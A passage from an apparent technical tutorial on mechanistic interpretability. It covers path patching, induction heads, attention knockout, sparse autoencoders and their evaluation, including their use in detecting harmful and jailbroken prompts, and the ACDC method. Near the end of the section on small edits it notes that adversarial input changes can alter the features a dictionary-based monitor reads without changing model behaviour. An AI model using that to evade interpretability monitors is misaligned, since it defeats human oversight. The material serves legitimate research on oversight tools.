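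| Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads | Three duplicate-token heads and four induction heads | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Keys of the induction heads | Previous-token heads: 2.2, 4.11 | Pass information about each token to the next position |

The other eight of the 26 heads are backups for the name movers. With all heads outside the circuit replaced by their average activations, the circuit achieved 87 percent of the full model's logit difference.

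Path patching located these heads, but Wang and colleagues needed other experiments to determine what the heads do. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

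They also studied what the S-inhibition heads pass on, by replacing these heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. Normally, the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John" by 3.55. The difference fell to 2.45 when the outputs came from sentences with different names in the same positions. It fell to −0.99 when they came from sentences in which the first "John" and "Mary" had swapped places, so the model preferred "John". The heads evidently pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position matters more.

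Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the same heads again and found large interactions. Restoring the output of name mover 9.9 in the source run had the largest effect of any head, 2.575. Removing its output from the base run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the 12th-largest effect. By contrast, removing the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads did damage, but restoring any one of them alone had almost no effect, because their signals matter only when other heads are also responding to a repeated name. Groups of heads interact as well. Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit push the model towards the correct name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name when it is disabled.

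Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. The model rules out "John" because the name is repeated, so repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this failure without the circuit. They also didn't fully explain it, because the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" too, which the analysis of ordinary sentences didn't cover.

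Merullo and colleagues repeated the procedure in GPT-2 Medium and found the same kinds of heads. Although the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, the one active negative head in GPT-2 Medium, 19.1, attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's score, which helps the model choose the correct name. Head 19.1 contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

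### Refining a hypothesis about induction heads

Induction heads help a model continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", they raise the logit of "athan" because "athan" followed "N" earlier. In the usual explanation, a previous-token head first records at each position which token came before. An induction head in a later layer then attends from the second "N" to the position after the first "N" and copies the token there.

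Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested how much of the behaviour this explanation covers in a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. They identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads from their attention patterns. They then measured the absolute change in loss at every token of 100,000 web texts, each cut to 300 tokens. When every path through the two induction heads received the source input, the loss changed by 0.702 on average. They set this value as 0 percent explained, so a hypothesis with that score is no better than the claim that the two heads don't matter.

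| Hypothesis | What the induction heads may use | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The current token for the query and the token to be copied for the value, both read directly; head 0.0's output for the key | 28.2% |
| Positional | The same tokens for query and value, also read through any first-layer head; for the key, only the token before the one to be copied, through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
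| Long | Three tokens, instead of one, for the query and for the key | 55.2% |
| Final | In head 1.5, also the token to be copied for the key | 73.5% |

The initial hypothesis, the simplest form of the usual explanation, missed most of the effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noticed that several first-layer heads attend partly from a token to itself. Such a head adds a transformed copy of the token to the residual stream, which an induction head could read along with the original. When each input was tested separately, adding these paths to the hypothesis raised the score from 48.7 to 72.6 percent for the query input and from 64.1 to 86.2 percent for the value input.

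The score for the key input rose by only about 2 points, to 55.8 percent, which suggested that tokens further back also mattered. Head 0.6, in the first layer, attended to several recent tokens. The model might therefore use a longer match, such as an earlier occurrence of the last two or three tokens rather than just the last one. The third hypothesis allowed for this by including three tokens of context.

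To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching attribution. This method takes a single base text, patches the paths outside P with many source inputs and calculates the average change in loss at each token. The sign of the change shows whether the patched model does worse or better than the original. They applied it to the paths through head 1.5, using a newspaper article about the musician Jon Batiste. The patched model did worse on repeats of tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport", but better on "Jazz" in "Newport Jazz Festival". The article had mentioned the Newport Folk Festival just before, so the original model predicted "Folk" after the second "Newport".

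This pattern suggested that head 1.5 has a second behaviour, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting. The head raises the logits of tokens that have already appeared, whatever came before them, especially tokens that tend to be repeated. To check this, they tested the third hypothesis on two subsets of the data and found that it explained about 76 percent of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only about 46 percent on less common tokens that had already appeared in the text. To parrot a token, the head has to recognise the token itself, not just the one before it. Adding the paths that let it do so raised the proportion explained over the whole dataset by 18.3 percentage points.

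A higher score after adding paths is weak evidence, since a hypothesis that includes every path explains 100 percent by definition. The stronger evidence for parroting is the difference between the two subsets and head 1.5's attention pattern, which favoured certain names, such as "Brazil" and "UFC", regardless of context. More than a quarter of the effect remained unexplained, even though the model has only 16 heads.

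### Cutting a route with attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks a route instead of replacing its signal, so it needs no source prompt. It is therefore useful for jailbreaks, which often have no matching prompt of the same length. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) introduced it to study how models complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". An attention head scores every position it can read from, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Setting a score to minus infinity before softmax makes its weight zero, so the later position can't read from the earlier one in that layer.

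Geva and colleagues applied this to about 1,200 statements in each of two models, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They blocked the last position from reading the subject ("Beats Music") in all heads of nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words ("is owned by") lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and the critical layers were earlier. The last position thus seems to receive the relation first and then the subject. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) used the same technique on factual prompts in several languages. In English and the other languages, the information reached the last position in layers 10 to 20.

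Researchers can also use knockout to check a route that path patching has found. In the task about coloured objects, Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find three heads, 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, that seemed to send later heads information about which object the question referred to. When they stopped these heads from attending to the question from the final position, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 percent, about the same as choosing one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9 percent. Blocking attention to just the object's name had about the same effect as blocking the whole question, but blocking just the word "color" did not lower accuracy, perhaps because other parts of the prompt also show that the answer is a colour.

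A knockout removes everything that one position reads from another, including information unrelated to the behaviour, whereas path patching replaces only what differs between two prompts. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes that a knockout also makes the head read more from the remaining positions, because the softmax redistributes the blocked weight to them. That study tests heads that connect a cultural item with the identity group associated with it. It blocks attention from the group's name to the item and, as a control, from the name of an unrelated group to the same item. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how models choose between options that have names and descriptions, blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers as controls. If blocking the control connections does as much damage as blocking the suspected route, the result reveals little about that route.

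### Loose uses of the term

Many papers describe path patching as replacing a head's output. If the change then spreads to everything downstream, the experiment is activation patching, even if the paper calls it path patching. Short descriptions often omit whether the change spreads. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a model that classifies particle jets, describes path patching as intervening on the outputs of individual heads, which could mean either method. Merullo and colleagues summarize the method similarly, but their appendix lists the four runs and specifies which components stay frozen. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) also freezes the other activations, and uses path patching to show that one head, 11.10, depends on four earlier heads, which turned out to be induction heads.

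Some variants fall between the two methods. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) use total-effect path patching in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They patch a sender, let all other components respond and record how the receiver's output changes. They then insert only this changed output into a fresh base run. The result includes effects that reach the receiver through other heads and MLP layers. They therefore caution that the arrows in their diagrams show causal dependencies but don't confirm direct connections. Their score also favours receivers that strongly affect the model's output, since an effect measured through a receiver can't exceed the receiver's own influence.

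## Decomposing activations with sparse dictionary learning

Path patching can show that a signal travels from one attention head to another, but not what the signal means. Sparse dictionary learning addresses this by expressing the signal as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

### An activation as a sum of a few directions

Suppose a network's activations had only two dimensions and a dictionary contained three directions, d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8). This dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the space has dimensions, so the same activation can be written as a sum of these directions in many ways. For example, (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 × d1 + 1.6 × d2, but it also equals 2 × d3, or any weighted average of the two sums. Dictionary learning looks for sums with few terms, on the assumption that only a few of a network's many features are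 active at once.

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, so the method has to learn them from a large sample of activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the two steps as:

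encoder: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers, and f is a list of M feature strengths, with M much larger than n. Each row of the matrix W_enc produces one feature's score for x, the bias b_enc raises or lowers that score, and the function σ turns low scores into zeros. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, b_dec is a constant vector, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first SAEs for language models used the ReLU function for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

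loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f1 + f2 + … + fM)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the total strength of all features. In the example, the penalty is 2.8λ when the activation is written with d1 and d2 but only 2λ when it is written with d3, so the penalty favours the single direction. Researchers usually fix the length of the directions or include it in the penalty. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by making every direction longer and every strength smaller, without making the sum any sparser.

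### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The encoder has to determine which features are active and how strongly. Suppose it scores each direction by its dot product with the activation. For (1.2, 1.6), d1 scores 1.2, d2 scores 1.6 and d3 scores 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2. Keeping all three scores would give (2.4, 3.2), twice the true activation, so the encoder must set the scores for d1 and d2 to zero.

An encoder with ReLU could do this by subtracting 1.6 from every score. That leaves −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and ReLU turns the −0.4 into 0. Only d3 remains, as it should, but its strength is 0.4 instead of 2. This underestimation is called shrinkage. The L1 penalty causes some shrinkage even with a perfect encoder. If only d3 is active, with strength c, the loss is (2 − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = 2 − λ/2 rather than at c = 2.

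TopK SAEs avoid the problem by keeping the k highest scores unchanged and setting the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, keep scores above it unchanged, and set all others to zero. Their training penalises the number of active features, known as L0, instead of their total strength.

| Encoder | Strengths of d1, d2, d3 | Reconstruction of (1.2, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
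| ReLU after subtracting 1.6 | 0, 0, 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| TopK with k = 1 | 0, 0, 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 1.6 | 0, 0, 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |

TopK allows the same number of features for every token, although some tokens may need more than others. JumpReLU and BatchTopK let the number vary. BatchTopK does this by keeping the highest scores across a whole batch of activations rather than for each activation separately.

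### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure but is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so each feature describes a step of the computation. The feature's encoder row shows what the step responds to, and its decoder column shows what the step adds to the residual stream.

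This makes transcoders convenient for building circuits out of features, as in attribution graphs. McDougall and colleagues note that with attention patterns held constant, the direct connection between two transcoder features in different layers is linear, so researchers can calculate it without patching. Skip transcoders add a linear map from input to output, so the sparse features only need to capture what a linear map can't. Cross-layer transcoders cover all of the model's MLP layers together, because one feature may span several layers.

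Transcoders have a harder task than SAEs because they imitate a computation rather than copy an activation. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs trained on the same MLP outputs, when both had the same number of active features.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

Early SAEs were trained on small language models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on large ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They used the residual stream halfway through the model because it is smaller than the MLP layers, so training takes less compute, and because they expected to find abstract features there. The residual stream should also help with features that the network builds up over several layers, since it sums the contributions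 of those layers.

They trained dictionaries of three widths. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. But many features were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Width of the dictionary | Dead features |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about 2% |
| 4 million | about 35% |
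| 34 million | about 65% |

Even so, the widest dictionary had about 12 million live features. Width matters because rarer concepts get features only in larger dictionaries.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both images and text, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to code errors, sarcasm, deception, flattery or dangerous content. Changing these features altered the model's output in ways that matched their labels. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of a deception feature, since a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies. They also acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test whether the features captured the model's computations.

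### Open dictionaries

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers have to work with other models. Several groups have published dictionaries for open models, so others don't have to train their own. The table draws on a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which adds a set of dictionaries for the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

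| Suite | Models | Activations covered | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders | SlimPajama (open) |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Same | Proprietary |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Same, plus dictionaries spanning several layers | Proprietary; open chat prompts for the chat models |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | Proprietary |
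| Qwen3-Instruct suite | Qwen3 chat models | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | FineWeb-Edu (open) |

Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and listed studying jailbreaks as one of its purposes. It covers every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its single-layer dictionaries have between about 16,000 and 1 million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active per token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models with dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time.

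For work on refusals, a dictionary's training text and the version of the model it is trained on matter as much as its width. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. A dictionary from a base model could lack features that arise only during that training. McDougall and colleagues therefore trained their dictionaries for the base Gemma 3 models further on the chat models, using prompts from real users and replies that the Gemma models generated. The Qwen3-Instruct suite also uses activations from chat models, but on web text rather than conversations.

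### Naming a feature and testing the name

Training produces directions and strengths but does not name the features. To name one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. With thousands or millions of features, this is too much work to do by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write a short description from the passages.

Researchers can then test the description. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini write a description of each feature from up to 15 passages. A separate copy of the model was given only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing would give 0.5. The test passages activated the feature at varying strengths. This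 matters because a description based on the strongest examples may not fit the weak ones.

Average interpretability scores for randomly sampled features can still be misleading, because they give a feature that is active on one in ten tokens the same weight as one that is active on one in a million. A researcher reading a prompt will encounter the common feature far more often, and McDougall and colleagues found that features that are active more often tend to be slightly harder to interpret.

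Researchers can start from a behaviour instead of naming all features. They collect examples with and without the behaviour, average each feature's strength within each group, and pick the features whose averages differ most. This is faster, but the chosen features may reflect any other difference between the groups, as with the mismatched prompt pairs in patching.

Steering tests whether a feature affects the output. The researcher adds a multiple of its direction d to the activation h while the model runs:

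h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt but switched to Chinese partway through. The Qwen team ranked the features by strength on the faulty reply and found a strongly active one for Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the reply stayed in English. This supports labeling the feature as Chinese text, but it explains little about why the model switched languages. Suppressing a direction for Chinese would probably stop the model from writing Chinese whatever had caused the switch, and the feature may have been active only because the reply already contained Chinese words.

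### Reconstruction error and model loss

A dictionary whose features have convincing names may still leave out much of the activation. The most common measure of what is missing is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − mean‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the dictionary does no better than always predicting the average activation. Papers often report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU, instead. In the two-dimensional example, the ReLU encoder's error is (0.96, 1.28), with a squared length of 2.56. The activation's squared length is 4, so if the average activation were zero, the FVU for this activation would be 2.56/4 = 0.64, even though the encoder selected the right feature.

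FVU weights errors in all directions equally, but some directions may affect the model's output much more than others. Researchers therefore also replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model and measure the increase in next-token loss. In Gemma Scope 2, dictionaries of the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs had about the same FVU, but those of the residual stream increased the loss more. This is unsurprising, because the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far. McDougall and colleagues trained a few dictionaries further with a loss that combines reconstruction error with the change in the model's output distribution.

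Published scores usually exclude some tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope leave out padding and the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Qwen-Scope filters out extremely large activations, which occur most often at the first token, but doesn't give the exact cutoff. Scores from different suites are therefore not directly comparable, and a good score doesn't show that a dictionary works on the excluded tokens.

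### Splitting, absorption and different seeds

In a wider dictionary, a broad feature often breaks into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, separate features for digits and letters in base64, a way of encoding data as text, may replace a single base64 feature. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but fails to activate in some cases where it should, because a narrower feature activates in its place.

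The two-dimensional example shows why this can happen. Suppose that d1 means "animal", that d2 means whatever sets dogs apart from other animals, and that every mention of a dog produces the activation (1.2, 1.6). Describing dogs as "animal" plus "dog-like" gives an L1 penalty of 2.8λ, whereas using a single "dog" direction, d3, gives 2λ. The penalty therefore favours a dictionary in which "animal" is active for cats and horses but not for dogs. This changes only the dictionary's description. The network still represents dogs as animals, since the activation includes the whole "animal" component.

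*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a more general version of this for the L1 objective. An optimal dictionary has no feature that is active only when another feature is also active, so it can't contain both an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature that always accompanies it. Splitting and absorption therefore don't show that the network itself lacks broad concepts, but they make it risky to conclude anything from an inactive feature. A feature labelled "harmful request" might be inactive on a jailbreak because the model didn't recognise the harm, or because a narrower feature for that kind of request was active in its place.

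Dorrell also found that real SAEs satisfied the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data but increasingly violated them as the test data became less similar to it. Jailbreaks, especially those with machine-optimised suffixes, are often unlike ordinary text, so a dictionary trained on web pages may describe them poorly.

Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting values for training, can learn substantially different dictionaries from the same data. If a "request for fiction" feature appears in one run but not the next, it is hard to tell whether the feature is part of the model or an artifact of the training run.

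Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more hopeful in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and prove that a dictionary with suitable sparsity then recovers the most common ones first. Wider dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of size 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of the features matched, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data. Some broad features split as the dictionary grew, then reappeared in still larger ones. These results suggest that a stable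 core of features exists, but that many others depend on the training text. The study didn't test chat models, where refusals occur.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Good reconstruction and sensible labels would be weak evidence if a dictionary could achieve them without learning the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this first on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with exactly the right width and sparsity.

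When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 feature directions at a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real networks, all four SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

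For real activations nobody knows the correct features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that were partly random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

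They trained these on the residual stream in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features each, and repeated the experiments on a later layer and on Llama-3-8B. Besides explained variance and the accuracy of the descriptions, they measured how well the single best feature detected a concept such as sentiment. They also tested whether an edit could change one fact but not related ones, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

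| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts precisely | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Most of these close results come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of 0.6 perpendicular to that value (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which leaves plenty of room for learning. The stricter versions did worse. Explained variance fell to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder, and the editing scores fell to about 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

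In concept detection, however, the frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE at one sparsity level, with both scoring 0.70. A dictionary of more than 70,000 features is likely to contain one that correlates with almost any concept by chance, so the feature that best separates jailbreaks from refused requests may be a chance correlation too. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests rather than of SAEs in general, and recommend requiring new kinds of SAE to beat these baselines clearly. They didn't test transcoders.

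### The negative results at Google DeepMind

Researchers can also judge dictionaries by comparing them with simpler methods on a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a comparison for detecting harmful requests in users' prompts, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They used activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. To make the task harder, they included prompts that contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as counting its words. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

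An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Probes on dictionary features did worse:

- A probe on the single best feature could not even fit the training examples.
- A probe on about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks.
- Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.
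- A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions was also significantly worse on the new data than one on the original activations.

The last result suggests that the dictionary had discarded information about harmful intent, so the choice of features wasn't the only weakness. The dictionaries did help Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a probe could have exploited. The researchers thought they could have found this without SAEs, given more time.

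Other tests at around the same time had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined probing under difficult conditions and found that adding SAEs to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, suggested that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to whether a dictionary is useful in practice. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that the team still held this position when it released the new suite.

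Some researchers questioned whether the test was fair. In the online discussion of the results, Sam Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes. In this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, not whether SAEs find those concepts. A fairer test would let a person inspect the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. Another commenter pointed out that a linear probe learns from labelled examples of the exact concept being tested, whereas an SAE might find the model's own, slightly different representation of harm.

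Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who produced the results, replied that the decision was based not only on this experiment but also on several failed applications and known faults such as absorption. Nanda would have accepted a slightly worse score, but saw the large gap as a sign that the dictionaries had missed the right concepts. Another member of the team compared SAEs to clustering, which can reveal useful patterns in data without finding its true categories.

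This comparison with clustering seems about right for explaining failures. A linear probe can detect harmful intent only because someone has decided to look for it, whereas a dictionary can reveal something nobody had thought of, such as the formatting differences in the training data. Smith and colleagues also consider debugging mysterious failures one of the more promising uses of SAEs.

### Sparse coding without an encoder

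Some of the trouble may come from the encoder, which computes all strengths in a single pass with a fixed formula. Sparse coding, the older technique SAEs are based on, has no encoder. For each activation, it starts from a rough guess and improves the strengths step by step until the loss stops falling. This takes much more computation but adapts to each input.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used artificial activations in 768 dimensions to measure how much the encoder loses. They kept the directions that a ReLU SAE had learned and recalculated only the strengths. With about 3,000 true features, the correlation between the recovered and true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. With about 12,000, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, because the directions were wrong. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, also found that recalculating the strengths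 didn't make up for the SAEs' poor dictionaries, but the same procedure worked almost perfectly when they supplied the true directions.

Choi and colleagues therefore use sparse coding during training as well. Their method, ConSDL, repeats three steps:

1. Search for the strengths that minimise the loss with the current directions, including the L1 penalty.
2. Keep the features that came out active and recalculate their strengths without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage. In the two-dimensional example, this restores d3 to a strength of exactly 2.
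3. Update the directions, with an extra penalty if features that are active together have very similar directions.

On the artificial data, ConSDL recovered nearly all features in all 16 settings, including those where SAEs failed. Choi and colleagues then compared runs with different seeds on activations from two vision and two language models. ConSDL's runs agreed 17.6 percent more on the directions and 35.9 percent more on the strengths than the average of six kinds of SAE. Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that they are right, but on the artificial data, the methods whose runs agreed most also tended to recover the most true features.

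Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried sparse coding on probing tasks like those on which SAEs had done poorly. It outperformed TopK SAEs on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B, and on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, it also beat probes on the raw activations. These results suggest that some of the failures come from SAEs rather than from sparse dictionaries in general. However, the largest artificial dictionary in Choi and colleagues' experiments had about 12,000 features, compared with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that learning the directions became much harder as the number of features grew.

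### Small edits that change the active features

When an attacker rewrites a request, the active features may change because the model represents the request's meaning differently. They may also change only because the wording is different, since features often respond to wording as well as meaning.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features before and after edits meant to preserve a sentence's meaning. They measured the overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists that share 14 features contain 26 different ones, so their overlap is 14/26, or 0.54. The table gives averages across layers for some of the dictionaries they tested:

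| Dictionary | One word replaced by a synonym | All content words replaced | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

With the GPT-2 SAE, swapping one word for a synonym replaced almost half of the 20 features, and rephrasing the sentence replaced about three quarters. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen changed from the biological sense of "culture" to the workplace sense.

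The dictionary is only partly responsible for this. A synonym from a thesaurus can change the meaning of a sentence, and Ladner and Althoff found that 21 percent of the single-word edits changed the language model's own next-word prediction. When they retrained the GPT-2 SAE to follow the model more closely under such edits, its largest possible error fell by about 90 percent. Even then, they could guarantee that the edits would preserve only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features, and they attribute this to the fragility of the model itself.

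Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence against the dictionaries in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They searched for tiny input changes that would alter the SAE's features, and in most scenarios they found ones that did so without notably changing the model's activations. In these cases the dictionary gave different descriptions of nearly the same signal.

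The two-dimensional dictionary has the same weakness. With TopK and k = 1, the activation (0.65, 1.89) scores 1.902 for d3 and 1.89 for d2, so only d3 is active. If the activation shifts by less than 2 percent of its length, to (0.62, 1.90), the scores become 1.892 and 1.90, and the description changes completely, with only d2 active.

A list of features that differ between a refused request and its jailbroken version therefore does not yet explain the jailbreak. As a control, researchers can reword the original request in several ways that the model still refuses. Features that change just as much between these versions probably reflect the wording. Researchers can then test the remaining features by patching. They should also compare the activations themselves, since an attacker who knows which dictionary a monitoring system uses could change the features it reads while barely changing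 the model's behaviour.

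## Searching large networks for the paths that matter

Even a small model has far too many paths to patch one at a time. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input receives the starting vectors and the output of every component in earlier layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 of these direct connections, called edges. Of these, 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 to the output.

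A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output. Consider a transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. At each attention layer, a signal can skip the layer or enter one of the 12 heads through one of three inputs, which makes 37 options. At each MLP layer, it can pass through or skip, which makes 2. Over 12 layers this gives (37 × 2)^12, or about 2.7 × 10^22 paths, before counting token positions separately. A computer that tested a billion paths per second would need more than 800,000 years to test them all.

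Automated methods search over edges. Patching every edge of GPT-2 small on 100 pairs of prompts takes about 3.2 million runs, which is feasible, but larger models have more edges and each run takes more compute.

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The algorithm starts with the whole network and removes edges by replacing each edge's value with its value from the source run.

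1. Order the components from the output back to the input.
2. At the first component, remove one incoming edge and run the base prompts.
3. Compare the result with the intact model's output, usually by KL divergence. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat this for the component's other incoming edges, then move on to the next component.

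The small network G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x from the explanation of path patching has six edges. Its output is 7 in the base run and 3 in the source run. With the absolute difference from 7 as the measure and a threshold of 1.5, ACDC would proceed as follows:

| Edge tested | Output without it | Rise in the difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 to output | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 | Remove |
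| f0 to output | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 | Keep |
| x to output | 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 | Remove |
| Each edge into f1 | 5 | 0 | Remove |
| x to f0 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 | Keep |

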